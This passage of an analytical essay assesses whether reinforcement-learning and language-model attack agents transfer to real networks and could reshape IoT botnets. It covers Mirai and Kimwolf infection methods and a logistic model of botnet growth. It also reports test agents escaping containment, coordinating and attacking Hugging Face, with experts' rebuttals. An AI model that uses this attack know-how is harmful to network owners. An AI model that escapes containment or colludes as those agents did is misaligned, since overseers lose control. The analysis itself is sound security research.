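| Random choice | – | 0.2% | 0% |
| Trained policy, no alignment | 21.7% | 13.5% | – |
| Hand-built features | 99.1% | 47.4% | 0% |
| Hand-built features and encoder | 60.5% | 45.2% | 100% |

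In NetSecGame, hand-built features more than tripled the unaligned policy's success rate, and adding the encoder did not raise it further. The policy with the encoder did much worse in CyberWheel than the one without it, which is why the drop between the two simulators shrank from 51.7 percentage points to 15.3, the result Saika and colleagues emphasise.

In CyberBattleSim, the policy with the encoder captured all eight machines it needed in each of 20 episodes. Without the encoder, it did nothing and captured none, while random choice captured an average of 2.6. The encoder's result is impressive, but the true success rate could be as low as 86%, even if the episodes were independent. Every episode also used a chain of machines, and Saika and colleagues leave branching networks to future work.

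The hand-written translation may account for some of the success. At one stage of an attack in CyberBattleSim, the translation goes through all the vulnerabilities in turn, so the policy doesn't have to choose one. Comparing the trained policy with a program that chose hosts at random but used the same translation would show how much the policy contributes. The random baseline seems to have chosen among CyberBattleSim's own actions instead, which is a harder task.

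The encoder also needs observations from the new simulator before the policy can work there. Saika and colleagues collected these by taking random actions, which is harmless in a simulator. On a real network, the same method would mean taking random actions against the target before the attack had properly begun.

### Real software

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) divides the gap between simulation and reality into two parts. The first is how faithfully the training environment reproduces the machines, their users and the opponent. The second is how well the designer has modelled the task, including what the agent can observe and what earns a reward. Using real machines reduces the first part but not necessarily the second. DeepExploit, an early RL agent, chose real exploits using the text that services use to identify themselves. According to *PentestChain*,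 it still did not generalise beyond the targets it had trained on.

Few researchers have tested simulator-trained policies on real software. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) reports that such tests are also rare for defensive agents, and attributes this partly to simulators so abstract that policies trained in them are difficult to transfer.

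NASimEmu has a simulator and an emulator that share the same interface. In the emulator, a program translates each of the agent's actions into a command for a real tool, then converts the output into the format used in training. Janisch and colleagues trained their shared-weight agent in simulation and ran it on an emulated network of ten virtual hosts, including the router and the attacker's own machine. They followed one run for 17 steps. The agent broke into the first machine and used it to find others, then captured one that held nothing valuable. It then moved to a different subnet, gained full control of a sensitive machine and recovered the data.

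This single successful run shows that a policy trained entirely in simulation can complete an attack on real software, but not how often it does so. Janisch and colleagues also left out a few steps in which the agent ran a useless scan. It is unclear whether the layout was new to the agent, because the main text describes the network as an example of a scenario type used in training, but the appendix names a type that was not used in training.

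The emulator was also built to match the simulator. Five of its six services were exploitable, and the agent's list of actions already contained an exploit for each. Janisch and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator assumes an exploit will work whenever the right service is present, whereas a real service may be patched or configured unusually.

Connections and exploits sometimes failed in the emulator for no obvious reason. The agent recovered by repeating the failed action, which it usually did because it had no memory and the failure didn't change its observation. Repeating an action helps only when the failure is temporary, not when an administrator has patched the service.

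Saika and colleagues also compared their transferred policies with a policy running in NASim's emulation mode, but they measured similarity, not success. They counted how often each policy used each type of action and calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions. If P and Q are the distributions, M is their average and H is entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices, then:

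JS(P, Q) = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1 with base-2 logarithms. For example, a policy that uses 50% scans and 50% exploits has a divergence of about 0.07 from one that uses 80% scans and 20% exploits. The transferred policies had divergences of 0.087 and 0.085 from the emulator policy, which Saika and colleagues describe as strong similarity.

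However, the original policy never won, even though its divergence before transfer was only 0.111. A policy can also use the right mixture of actions in the wrong order or on the wrong machines. The measurement makes transfer to real software a little more plausible, but Saika and colleagues call direct emulation an open challenge. They expect problems with mismatched exploit versions, delayed or indirect evidence of whether an action worked, and services that behave inconsistently.

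### Building the simulator from a real machine

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, took a different approach. Their method, GAP, starts with real software and uses it to build the simulator:

1. An agent learns to attack a virtual machine with one known vulnerability, and the method records what the agent's scans return.
2. These records become a simulated copy of the machine.
3. A language model writes variants of the copy with different ports, software versions and operating systems, and human experts check whether they are plausible.
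4. The agent trains on the variants with MAML, the meta-learning method that also appeared in the comparison of address changes.
5. The agent attacks new virtual machines that have the same vulnerability but different configurations.

Zhou and colleagues did this for 20 vulnerabilities and tested each agent on three altered machines without further training. An agent could earn up to 1,000 points for taking over a machine and smaller amounts for useful information.

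| Method | Success on altered machines | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|
| April, an earlier RL method | 14% | 990 |
| PPO | 44% | 624 |
| GAP with three variants | 83% | 172 |
| GAP with five variants | 92% | 52 |
| GAP with eight variants | 91% | 61 |

All the methods did well on the original machines, so the low scores of April and PPO reflect a failure to generalise. GAP largely solved this problem with only five variants. This result is the best evidence here that simulation can prepare a policy for real software, and it comes from 60 altered machines rather than one run.

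The task was narrower than the success rate might suggest. Each agent was trained and tested on the same single vulnerability, so it mainly had to learn which details to ignore. A script that always used the exploit that had worked in training might have done as well if it could adjust to a different port, but Zhou and colleagues compared GAP only with other RL methods.

When the vulnerability changed, the agent needed more training on the new machine. GAP reduced the average training time from 4,045 seconds to 2,429, while April took 3,129. The reduction is useful, but the agent still needed about 40 minutes of trial and error against the target. The experiments also involved one machine at a time, so the agent did not have to move through a network. Zhou and colleagues describe their environments as somewhat idealised and say they left out decoy machines and the behaviour of network protocols,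 among other things.

### Networks with active defences

The experiments described so far did not include a defender. *DYNAS* (Hassan, Islam and colleagues, 2026) extended NASimEmu's simulator to study what happens when the network reacts. Its simulated intrusion detection records suspicious activity on each host and can respond by isolating, patching or more closely monitoring it. Scans sometimes return false results, services disappear temporarily, and actions can time out.

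Three of the four agents compared are "flat" baselines, which choose every action directly: a graph neural network, an attention-based network and the shared-weight design from NASimEmu. The fourth, Pen-DHRL, has a manager that sets a goal for several steps and a worker that chooses the actions. Each agent trained either with all defences active from the start or in stages, with no defences for the first 30% of training, weak ones for the next 30% and full ones for the rest.

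When agents trained against full defences from the start, the three flat baselines had negative average returns in all four scenarios, while Pen-DHRL had positive returns in all four. With staged training, all four agents had positive returns in every scenario.

The table shows the average number of sensitive hosts the agents captured in two of the scenarios. The second scenario changes the layout and other settings. The last column for each scenario comes from a separate experiment in which agents were trained without intrusion detection and then tested with it.

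| Agent | Reference: full defences from start | Reference: staged | Reference: no detection in training | Changed: full defences from start | Changed: staged | Changed: no detection in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen-DHRL | 29.6 | 30.4 | 27.8 | 9.4 | 14.9 | 11.4 |
| Graph network | 1.0 | 28.5 | 30.6 | 0.0 | 13.8 | 8.3 |
| Shared weights | 2.2 | 29.8 | 30.9 | 0.0 | 14.5 | 8.8 |
| Attention | 1.1 | 27.4 | 26.9 | 0.0 | 9.5 | 0.1 |

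The flat baselines did worse when they met full defences too early in training than when they never met intrusion detection in training at all. Hassan and colleagues say this is because an untrained policy collects heavy penalties before it reaches anything valuable, so it learns to give up early. The early penalties are plausible, but giving up early doesn't fit their results, since these agents usually continued to the 400-step limit. As with sparse networks in NASimJax, agents seem to need some success on easy problems before they can learn from hard ones.

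In the reference scenario, training without detection hardly reduced the number of captured hosts, but it made some attacks much less efficient. The graph-network agent took an average of 356 steps, compared with 117 after staged training. In the changed scenario, every agent captured fewer hosts than after staged training, and the attention-based agent captured almost none. A good result on an undefended network is therefore weak evidence of how the same policy would perform on a defended one.

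These results show that RL agents can succeed despite simulated defences, but they can't show how a policy would do against a competent security team. The defences follow fixed rules, and Hassan and colleagues leave defenders that adapt for future work. Their simulator also gives the agent a measure of how close each host is to raising an alert. They argue that authorised testers often have this kind of access, but an intruder normally would not.

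### A test that could settle the question

None of these experiments combines unseen networks, real software and active defences. A convincing test would need all three. People who didn't help develop the agent should build the networks after training has finished, and the developers shouldn't be able to adjust the policy or its translation program afterwards. The networks should differ in size, layout, software and configuration. Some should have a security team that can investigate and respond as it normally would.

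The organisers could also find out where a policy fails by testing it under three conditions: in a simulated copy of each network, on the real machines without defenders, and on the same machines with defenders. If it solved 90% of the simulated copies but only 40% of the undefended real networks, the simulator or the translation program would be the main problem. If its success rate fell only when defenders were present, making the simulator's exploits more accurate wouldn't help much.

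For judging whether an agent will succeed on new networks, the number of networks tested matters more than the number of attempts on each. An agent that succeeded on all of ten independently chosen networks could still have a true success rate as low as 74%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If it succeeded on 60 out of 60, that lower limit would be about 95%. Running the agent hundreds of times on one network can show how consistently it succeeds there, but not whether it would succeed on another.

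The agent should also compete against strong scripts that use the same translation program. Besides a decision tree such as Penbox, the organisers could include a script that scans each machine and tries the known exploits that fit it in a sensible order.

Finally, the researchers should publish every run, including the failures and the useless steps. For each failure, other researchers need to know whether the policy chose a bad action, the translation program parsed a result incorrectly, the exploit failed on that configuration, or the defenders stopped the attack. More training might improve the policy's choices, but it would do little for a translation program that parses a scanner's output incorrectly.

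## Two views of what attack agents mean for IoT networks

Policies often fail on networks that differ from the ones they were trained on. Attackers of IoT devices may never face this problem, because a camera or TV box is usually one of thousands of identical units. Criminals have broken into such devices for years with programs that make almost no decisions. Some people expect attack agents to change this, because they think the simple programs miss a great many devices that software able to work out its own next step could reach. Sceptics think the simple programs already compromise most of the devices worth attacking.

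### The case for large change

Before a criminal can add a new model of camera to a botnet, somebody has to study it, find a flaw and write a program that uses it. That takes skill, so it is worth doing only if:

reachable devices × income per device > cost of developing the attack

Suppose an operator expects to earn $1 from each captured device. If a specialist charges $20,000 to develop the attack, the operator needs more than 20,000 reachable units of that model to profit. If an agent can do the same work for $200, just over 200 units are enough. These figures are invented, but cheaper expertise would make rarer devices worth attacking.

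An agent might also cope with a device it wasn't prepared for. A fixed script stops when it gets a response its author didn't expect, whereas a language model can read the error message and try something else. The best model that Luo and colleagues tested broke into most of its targets in at least one of three attempts. The targets were servers, not cameras, but the model had no information about which flaw each one had.

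Many agents can also work at the same time. Devices in a botnet already do this, but each repeats the same few steps, whereas agents could make different decisions and share the results. This happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate. About 700 of them took part in attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, dividing the work and sharing what they found.

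Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, based the best-known warning on this incident. In an essay of 12 September 2026, he warned that a similar swarm might seize "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" within six to twelve months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Nobody can check the forecast yet, because that period ends between March and September 2027. The essay argued for slowing down AI development and gave few details of how the takeover would happen.

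Two security specialists quoted in Axios by Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, find the danger plausible. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel thinks that persistent swarms could already cause billions of dollars in damage, because they would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers. Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti argues that thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions very quickly could cause serious disruption. Madduluri's scenario doesn't involve IoT devices, so it supports Amodei's estimate of the damage more than the idea of a botnet.

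The remaining argument is that a camera or router can lead an attacker to more valuable machines. Home and office networks often treat any device already connected as trusted. Krebs on Security (2026), the journalist Brian Krebs's news site, quotes University of Sherbrooke researchers who studied 911S5, a service that rented out the internet connections of infected computers. They found that a customer could use an infected machine to reach internal websites and other shared resources on the same network. A router is even more useful to an attacker, who can use it to choose where a browser goes when someone types in a web address. By 2012, malware called DNSChanger had already hijacked searches on more than half a million routers.

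### The case for little change

Mirai, which began to spread on 1 August 2016, needed no adaptive software. Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, reconstructed its method from its published source code and from more than 1,000 samples of the malware:

1. An infected device contacted internet addresses more or less at random, looking for devices that accepted remote logins.
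2. When one answered, the malware tried ten logins, chosen at random from a fixed list of 62.
3. If a login worked, the malware reported it to a central server.
4. A separate program then logged in, checked what kind of system the device had and installed a matching copy of the malware.
5. The new device started looking for others while it waited for orders.

BASHLITE, an older malware family, used only six user names and 14 passwords. Mirai's list included most of these and added logins for particular routers, cameras and other devices.

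Antonakakis and colleagues measured the Mirai botnet by monitoring 4.7 million internet addresses. Mirai's messages had an unusual feature that made them easy to recognise. The researchers counted the devices scanning at the start of each hour instead of totalling every address they saw, because a home device's address can change, and that total would then count the same device several times.

By this measure, Mirai had 64,500 devices after 20 hours. It levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 in September 2016, briefly reached 600,000 at the end of November and fell to about 100,000 by late February 2017. In October 2016, a Mirai attack overwhelmed Dyn, a company whose servers helped browsers find websites, and made Amazon, Netflix, Twitter and other sites unreachable for many people. Antonakakis and colleagues attribute Mirai's success partly to its simplicity, which let it infect many different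 kinds of device. They conclude that even novice techniques can capture enough weak devices to threaten some of the best-defended targets.

Mirai jumped to 600,000 infections because a person added an attack that worked on a new group of devices. The new version was no better than the old one at making decisions. Mirai's author had published the code at the end of September, and competing groups were running their own versions. One group added an attack on a flaw in the way internet providers manage their customers' routers. The number of infections fell again after Deutsche Telekom, one of the affected providers, fixed its routers.

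Specialists objected to Amodei's forecast within days. Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security company iVerify, told Axios that taking over the entire internet would be expensive and nearly impossible because it is made up of so many separate networks and technologies. Dhamani also asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch of the security company Expel called a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that such forecasts leave out the steps between the idea and the result.

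They have a good case that a botnet is unlikely to take over the whole internet. Kimwolf, one of the largest recent botnets, has about two million devices, or roughly 0.01% of the 21.3 billion IoT connections that Transforma Insights counted for 2025. But according to Krebs on Security, Kimwolf can keep nearly any website offline for days. Amodei could therefore be wrong about the size of a future botnet and still be right that it would do enormous damage.

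Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, made a different objection. An ordinary botnet costs little to run because its devices belong to other people, while a swarm of AI agents needs models and computing power. A company that provides a model over the internet can monitor the attacker and cut off access. An attacker who uses an open-weight model avoids this monitoring but must still pay for computing power. Lee calls this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, adds that few computers in the world could host the best models (Ortutay, 2026, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, Associated Press).

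Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with technological risks, disagrees that costs would restrain an agent for long. He told the Associated Press that an agent could arrange to run on a cloud provider's machines, then obtain money or break into more hardware. This is a stronger reply to Lee than to Thickstun, since stolen money would pay for computing but would not create more machines that can run a large model. In any case, an agent would gain little computing power from captured cameras.

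However, Lee's objection applies only if the agents have to keep working after they have designed the attack. They could instead find a flaw and write an ordinary worm that exploits it and spreads without using a model. The security company Calif has come close to this. According to Sabin, its researchers used AI models to help build a worm that could hijack accounts on the messaging service WeChat and spread to the victims' contacts without anyone clicking on anything. If criminals used AI this way to attack cameras, the result would be a conventional botnet with conventional running costs, and a provider could not stop it by closing an account.

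Other critics dispute what the Hugging Face incident proves. Vishal Misra of Columbia University told the Associated Press that the agents did what they had been trained to do and that the test environment's security was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne called the incident negligence. These are good reasons to doubt that the agents had rebelled, but weaker reasons to doubt that agents could build a botnet, because a criminal would give them that goal deliberately and would have no reason to contain them.

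### Guessing, looking and adapting

In the earlier scan-or-guess calculation, guessing was better when there were very few possibilities, as with identical cameras, and scanning first was better when there were more. By that calculation, Mirai should have scanned first because it had 62 logins to choose from, but it guessed and did very well.

Part of the explanation is that attempts to identify infected devices often failed. Antonakakis and colleagues tried to do this from the text that the devices' services returned. They wrote their own recognition rules because the standard ones did badly, but they could still identify only 22% of the responses from Telnet, the remote-login service that Mirai attacked first.

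Suppose that exactly one of 62 equally likely logins works on a device, and that identifying the device reveals which one. An attacker who tries them in turn needs 31.5 attempts on average. One who can always identify the device needs two steps, one to look and one to log in. If looking works only 22% of the time, the average is:

1 + 0.22 × 1 + 0.78 × 31.5 ≈ 26 steps

That saves less than a fifth of the work. If a language model could identify 80% of devices, perhaps by reading their login pages, the average would fall to about eight steps. The operator might not care about this improvement, because the guessing runs on infected devices whose owners pay for the electricity.

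Repetition also makes up for bad guesses. If Mirai chose ten different logins on each visit, each visit had a 16% chance of including the right one. After ten visits to the same device, the chance of at least one success would be 83%. Mirai didn't need to record failed logins, since another infected device was likely to try again.

Guessing is riskier for an attacker when a failed attempt can damage the device. Bursztein explains in *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* that the Mirai variant that attacked Deutsche Telekom's customers was faulty. It knocked about 900,000 routers offline while trying to infect them. The man behind it admitted in court that he had wanted to control the routers quietly. Instead, he lost the devices and alerted the provider. An attacker who had first checked how these routers responded might have kept them.

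A script can also inspect a device before choosing an attack. Mirai's installation program used fixed rules to check each device's system and choose which copy of the malware to install. A script can contain a long table that matches device models to attacks, so an agent has an advantage only when the device is missing from the table or doesn't respond as expected.

Even then, someone has to solve the problem only once for each group of identical devices. At CheckMate's average of $0.68 per task, working out one attack for each of 100 device models would cost $68, and a script could then repeat each attack on other devices of the same model. CheckMate's tasks involved known flaws. Finding a new flaw would cost more, but the operator would still pay for it only once per model.

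An agent would have more of an advantage against devices that differ from unit to unit. None of the six best-selling devices that van Harten and colleagues bought had a shared factory password. If every unit has its own password, a password list like Mirai's won't work, and identifying the model doesn't reveal the password. The intruder then needs a software flaw, which may exist only in certain versions or configurations. When there are many possible versions and an attack could crash the device, examining it first is clearly better. An agent could also help if owners had changed enough settings to make the standard attack fail, though most camera owners probably leave the settings alone.

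### What recent botnets relied on

An intruder can't capture more devices than the following product allows, however cleverly the malware behaves:

devices in use × share the attacker can reach × share of those with a flaw the attacker can use

The router attack raised the last number for Mirai. Kimwolf's operators raised the middle one.

Kimwolf grew rapidly in late 2025. Benjamin Brundage, an undergraduate who founded the security company Synthient, investigated how it spread, and Krebs on Security published the findings in January 2026. Synthient counted more than two million infected devices, while the Chinese security company XLab put the figure at at least 1.8 million. About two thirds were Android TV boxes with no built-in security or authentication.

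Most of these boxes were behind home routers, where an attacker on the internet normally can't reach them. Kimwolf's operators reached them through residential proxy services, which let customers send traffic through other people's home connections. These services should block customers from contacting other devices in those homes, but the largest, IPIDEA, failed to do so. Many of the boxes had also shipped with a diagnostic feature switched on that gave anyone on the home network full control without a password.

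The sceptics are right that the intrusions needed no adaptation, because there was nothing to guess or work out on each TV box. Finding the route took ingenuity, but people did that once and a script then reused the route. The sceptics also tend to treat the number of reachable devices as something a cleverer attacker can't change, yet Kimwolf's operators changed it by a very large amount.

Krebs on Security also reports that criminals had exploited the weakness for months but only a handful of them seemed to know about it, which supports the other view. If everyone with a botnet could have found this route, others would presumably have used it too, so the knowledge was scarce. Agents that are good at finding such weaknesses could make this knowledge more common among both attackers and defenders. IPIDEA blocked the route after Brundage reported it, and this appears to have worked.

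Aisuru, a botnet that XLab first described in late 2024, is less useful as evidence because early reports confused it with Kimwolf. Brundage suspected that Kimwolf was a version of Aisuru for Android devices, but Krebs on Security later concluded that it had probably blamed Aisuru for some of Kimwolf's activity and that different groups appeared to run the two botnets. CNews' *Ликвидация ботнетов Aisuru и Kimwolf не позволила улучшить ситуацию с DDoS-атаками* (2026) reports that an international police operation shut down both in late March 2026, but that attacks that flood websites with traffic did not become less of a problem in Russia. The report appears to come from StormWall, which sells protection against these attacks, so it deserves some caution. If it is right, other botnets quickly replaced the two that were shut down.

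Some botnet operators don't need an attack agent to break into devices, because the malware is installed at the factory. In November 2026, Google and its partners dismantled one such botnet, XCPE, which consisted of more than 1.3 million TV boxes. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) reports that Google concluded the manufacturer, Videostrong, was responsible. Experts involved expected the operation to also cut the botnet's access to over 10 million other compromised devices, including karaoke machines.

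Popa, another botnet of TV boxes, has relayed traffic through millions of devices for four years, according to Krebs on Security's *‘Popa’ Botnet Linked to Publicly-Traded Israeli Firm* (2026). The traffic has links to advertising fraud, account theft and the mass copying of websites. Mirai itself is still in use ten years after it appeared. *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026) describes a botnet discovered in August 2026 whose developers kept Mirai's framework and added more advanced features.

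These cases are good evidence that a criminal can build a very large botnet today without adaptive software, but weaker evidence about what would happen if easily compromised devices disappeared. Operators have no reason to develop adaptive tools while such devices are plentiful, so these cases don't show that the tools would make no difference. If regulators forced insecure TV boxes off the market and every camera had its own password, operators would have to choose between smaller botnets and better tools.

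### Reinforcement-learning experiments on IoT

Direct experiments could show whether a trained agent captures IoT devices that a script would miss. Researchers have published very few experiments that involve IoT devices, and the two described here study other problems.

*RESTRAIN* (Alam, Das and colleagues, 2025) simulated a smart home in which one device's report can trigger another device's action. For example, the owner might set a rule that unlocks the front door and opens a window if the thermostat reports 120°F, in case of fire. An attacker who can send a false temperature report can then open the door without tampering with the lock. The simulation used data from 12 event sources and 48 sensors.

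The attack agent has only two actions, gathering information and sending a false report. The defence agent can either assess the situation or block a suspicious trigger. Both learn with a version of the deep Q-network that has an LSTM memory, and each tries to infer the other's latest action. The attack agent's rewards are:

- for gathering information: r₁ − λ log κ
- for sending a false report: r₂ + log n − λn + r₃

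Here r₁ and r₂ are basic rewards for the two actions, and r₃ is a bonus for a report that helps trigger the attacker's goal. The variable κ is the number of times in a row the agent has gathered information, and n is the number of false reports so far. The factor λ rises from 0 towards 1 as the attack approaches its goal.

Alam and colleagues wanted an agent that sends few false reports, to avoid detection, and their formula largely guarantees this. Halfway to the goal, where λ = 0.5, the terms that depend on n total −0.5 for one report, −0.31 for two and −0.40 for three, using natural logarithms. Two reports therefore score highest, apart from any bonus. The agent sends few reports because of this formula, not because it has learned when real homes raise an alarm.

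Training lasted 350 episodes. Both agents began aggressively, then relied more on gathering information and assessing the situation. After about 110 episodes, the attack agent could no longer get more than halfway to its goal. This result is encouraging for defenders, but Alam and colleagues didn't compare the defence agent with a simple fixed rule, such as blocking any fire report that a second sensor doesn't confirm. They left tests on real devices for future work.

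RESTRAIN also assumes that the attacker can't compromise the hub that connects the devices, but already has the devices' credentials from public forums or manufacturers' websites, so the agent never has to break into anything. The agent has only two actions. It learns when to attack but can't choose a method, so the experiment can't show whether an intruder needs to adapt to unfamiliar devices.

*Reinforcement Learning-Based Adaptive Penetration Testing Framework for Wireless Communication* (Tleuberdin, Malakhov and colleagues, 2026) did use real equipment. Its Q-learning agent tried to disconnect devices from a Wi-Fi network of one router, a laptop, a phone and a smart humidifier. At each step, the agent chose one or two types of disruption and their intensity. It earned 0.5 points for each device it disconnected and 5 points for disconnecting all of them, plus very small rewards for signs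 that devices were trying to reconnect.

The best combination succeeded in 12% of attempts against WPA2, the older of two Wi-Fi security standards, and the best one against the newer standard, WPA3, succeeded in 7%. Tleuberdin and colleagues also report 100% precision, but only because their scoring counts every attempt as one that should have succeeded, which makes false positives impossible. The only IoT device, a humidifier, didn't support WPA3, so the WPA3 test included no IoT devices.

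Different combinations worked best against the two standards. Tleuberdin and colleagues take this as a sign that learning is useful, but a table listing the best combination for each standard would work just as well. The differences between combinations are also small. On WPA2, the three successful ones they list had success rates of 8%, 10% and 12%, which could easily differ by chance even with 100 attempts at each. They acknowledge that they didn't compare their agent with random choice or a fixed script, and that one router and three devices are too few for firm conclusions.

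A successful attack of this kind doesn't give the intruder control of any device. It also works only within radio range, so it can't produce a botnet that spreads across the internet.

This evidence is far too thin to support either side. Neither experiment trained an agent to take control of an IoT device or compared an agent with the scripts that criminals already use. Ragsdale and colleagues found that a compressed policy could run on IoT hardware, which shows that the policy fits in memory but not that it can break in. A more useful experiment would test an agent and a good script on, say, 50 different device models with current firmware, some with settings that their owners had changed. Researchers would count the devices that only the agent captured, then add the agent's solutions to the script's table and count how many of those devices the script could now capture.

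### Beyond the first device

Adaptation probably matters more after the first intrusion than during it. TV boxes of the same model are alike, but the networks around them differ. One network might contain only a phone and a printer, while another might contain a company's customer database. Moving from the box to the database requires the kind of multi-step attack that NASim and similar simulators represent, and a fixed script is less likely to be enough.

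Botnet operators don't seem to do much of this. According to Synthient, Kimwolf's operators made money by installing apps, selling proxy bandwidth and selling attacks on websites. For these purposes, one home connection is about as good as another. Exploring each network would also take a lot of labour, since spending an hour on each of two million networks would take one person about 1,000 years of full-time work.

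Agents could do this work in parallel. At CheckMate's $0.68 per task, one task on each network would cost about $1.4 million, and most homes probably contain nothing worth that effort. A criminal would do better to pick out company addresses with an ordinary script and send agents only there. IoT Analytics estimates that 45% of IoT devices are in enterprises, so there may be many suitable targets.

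Such a criminal might not even need a botnet, because access is already for sale. Google found that Videostrong sold other criminals access to its infected TV boxes and installed their malware for them. Someone with a capable attack agent could buy a way into thousands of networks. The number of infected devices would stay the same, but each could do more harm to the network around it. This seems more plausible than a takeover of the entire internet, though neither IoT experiment tested whether an agent could move from a captured device to another machine.

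## How fast and how far an attack agent could spread

Malware that passes from device to device spreads much like an infectious disease. At first, nearly every vulnerable device is uninfected, so each infected device finds new victims at a steady rate and the total doubles at regular intervals. Growth slows as more attempts reach devices already in the botnet. The logistic model describes this pattern with a few parameters. Some of them would differ between a fixed script and an attack agent, so the model gives a rough idea of when an agent would build a larger botnet than a script and when it would only build its botnet more slowly.

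### The logistic model

Five quantities determine how the botnet grows:

- *a* is the number of addresses that each infected device tries per hour.
- *v* is the share of those addresses that lead to a vulnerable device.
- *p* is the chance that an attempt on a vulnerable device succeeds.
- *K* is the number of devices that are both reachable and vulnerable.
- *c* is the share of infected devices that the botnet loses per hour, for instance because owners restart or repair them.

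At the start, each infected device captures r = a × v × p new devices per hour. Once the botnet has I devices, a share I/K of the vulnerable devices already belong to it, and attempts on those achieve nothing. The change in the number of infected devices per hour is therefore:

r × I × (1 − I/K) − c × I

While the botnet is small, it doubles every ln 2 / (r − c) hours, where ln 2 is about 0.69. It levels off at K × (1 − c/r) devices. If c is larger than r, the botnet shrinks from the start.

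Mirai gives an idea of realistic values. Suppose that 300,000 devices are vulnerable among the 4.3 billion addresses in the internet's older numbering system, which Mirai searched. About one address in 14,300 then leads to a vulnerable device. Mirai tried ten of its 62 logins on each visit, so p is about 0.16. If each infected device tries 50,000 addresses per hour, or about 14 per second, and clean-up is negligible:

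r = 50,000 × (1/14,300) × 0.16 ≈ 0.56 per hour

The doubling time is then about 74 minutes. Bursztein reports that Mirai doubled every 76 minutes in its early hours. The figure of 50,000 is a guess that makes the two numbers agree, but a reasonable one. Antonakakis and colleagues counted a device as scanning only if it tried at least five addresses per second, which is 18,000 per hour.

### From 100 devices to half a million

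Suppose a botnet starts with 100 devices and could eventually capture a million. The number of doublings it needs to reach half of them is:

log₂(1,000,000/100 − 1) ≈ 13.3

A botnet would need 12.3 doublings to grow from 100 devices to 500,000 if nothing slowed it down. The shortage of uninfected devices adds only one more, for a total of 13.3. That takes about 17 hours at Mirai's early speed, or 40 days if the botnet doubles every three days.

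The number of vulnerable devices has little effect on these times if the doubling time stays the same. With ten million devices instead of one million, the botnet needs only 3.3 more doublings to reach half of them. The number of devices the operator starts with matters more. Starting with 10,000, perhaps by buying access to them, reduces the doublings needed from 13.3 to 6.6, which halves the time.

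The model is less accurate after the early hours. Mirai had 64,500 devices after 20 hours. Under the model, with a limit of 300,000 devices and the same doubling time, it would have reached 270,000 just over six hours later, but its size did not stabilize until September, weeks later.

Antonakakis and colleagues describe several features of Mirai that the simple calculation leaves out. The malware disappeared when a device restarted, so the botnet kept losing devices and had to capture them again. Rival botnets also competed for the same devices, and Mirai shut down any competing malware it found. K was not fixed either. The researchers' samples contained 48 different login lists with 371 passwords in total, and later versions attacked 11 protocols besides Telnet. Each addition could make more devices vulnerable.

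The model also assumes that any infected device can reach any vulnerable one, but home routers usually prevent this. A TV box behind a router can attack a printer in the same home, but not an identical TV box next door, unless the operator has found a route between them, such as the proxy services Kimwolf's operators used. A million vulnerable TV boxes could therefore be on a million separate networks. An agent that got into one network might capture everything on it within an hour but be unable to spread further.

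### How quickly clean-up has to work

The doubling time of a real botnet already reflects ordinary restarts and repairs. To stop its growth, defenders have to remove additional devices at least as fast as the botnet is growing. The average time an infected device can remain in the botnet before this extra clean-up removes it is:

doubling time / ln 2

The table compares a botnet that doubles at Mirai's early speed with one that doubles every three days. Both start with 100 devices and would level off at a million without extra clean-up. The last row shows the effect of extra clean-up that takes ten days on average, which is too slow to stop either botnet.

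| | Doubles every 76 minutes | Doubles every three days |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach 500,000 devices without extra clean-up | 17 hours | 40 days |
| Average removal time that stops growth | 1.8 hours | 4.3 days |
| Eventual size if extra clean-up takes ten days | 992,000 | 567,000 |

The same cleanup effort removes less than 1% of the fast botnet but 43% of the slow one, whose doubling time rises from 3 days to 5.3. Cleanup therefore puts a slow-spreading agent at a major disadvantage. Without it, the slow botnet reaches the same size as the fast one a few weeks later.

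These calculations assume that a device can catch the infection again as soon as someone has removed it. That is realistic for a restart, which leaves the weak password or software flaw in place. A repair that fixes the flaw also reduces K, so it helps more than the table shows.

### Thinking longer or trying more often

An agent that examines each device makes fewer attempts per hour than a script, so *a* is lower. But it may be able to break into more kinds of device, which raises *v* and K, and it may succeed more often, which raises *p*.

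If ten times as many devices are vulnerable to an agent as to the Mirai-like script in the example, and the agent always succeeds against them, it could grow as fast with about 800 attempts per hour instead of 50,000. That leaves 4.5 seconds per address, which is hardly enough for a language model to read a login page and decide what to do.

But an agent only has to reason about the devices that answer, because an ordinary scanning program can discard the many addresses that don't respond with little computation. To match Mirai's early speed, each infected device has to produce one new infection every 1.8 hours. To double every three days, it has to produce one every 4.3 days. CheckMate, the combination of a language model and a planner described earlier, averaged under eight minutes per task. If it worked at that speed against IoT devices, it could fail on a dozen of them for each one it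 captured and still keep up with Mirai. Reasoning therefore doesn't necessarily make an attacker slow, but the attacker's speed depends on how much computing power is available for it.

The next table shows how much an attacker could gain from a wider choice of targets. All three attackers start with 100 devices. The numbers of vulnerable devices are invented.

| Attacker | Devices it could capture | Doubling time | Time to reach half |
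|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | 300,000 | 76 minutes | 15 hours |
| Agent that works on every device itself | 3 million | Three days | 45 days |
| Agent that prepares attacks for a script | 3 million | 76 minutes | 19 hours |

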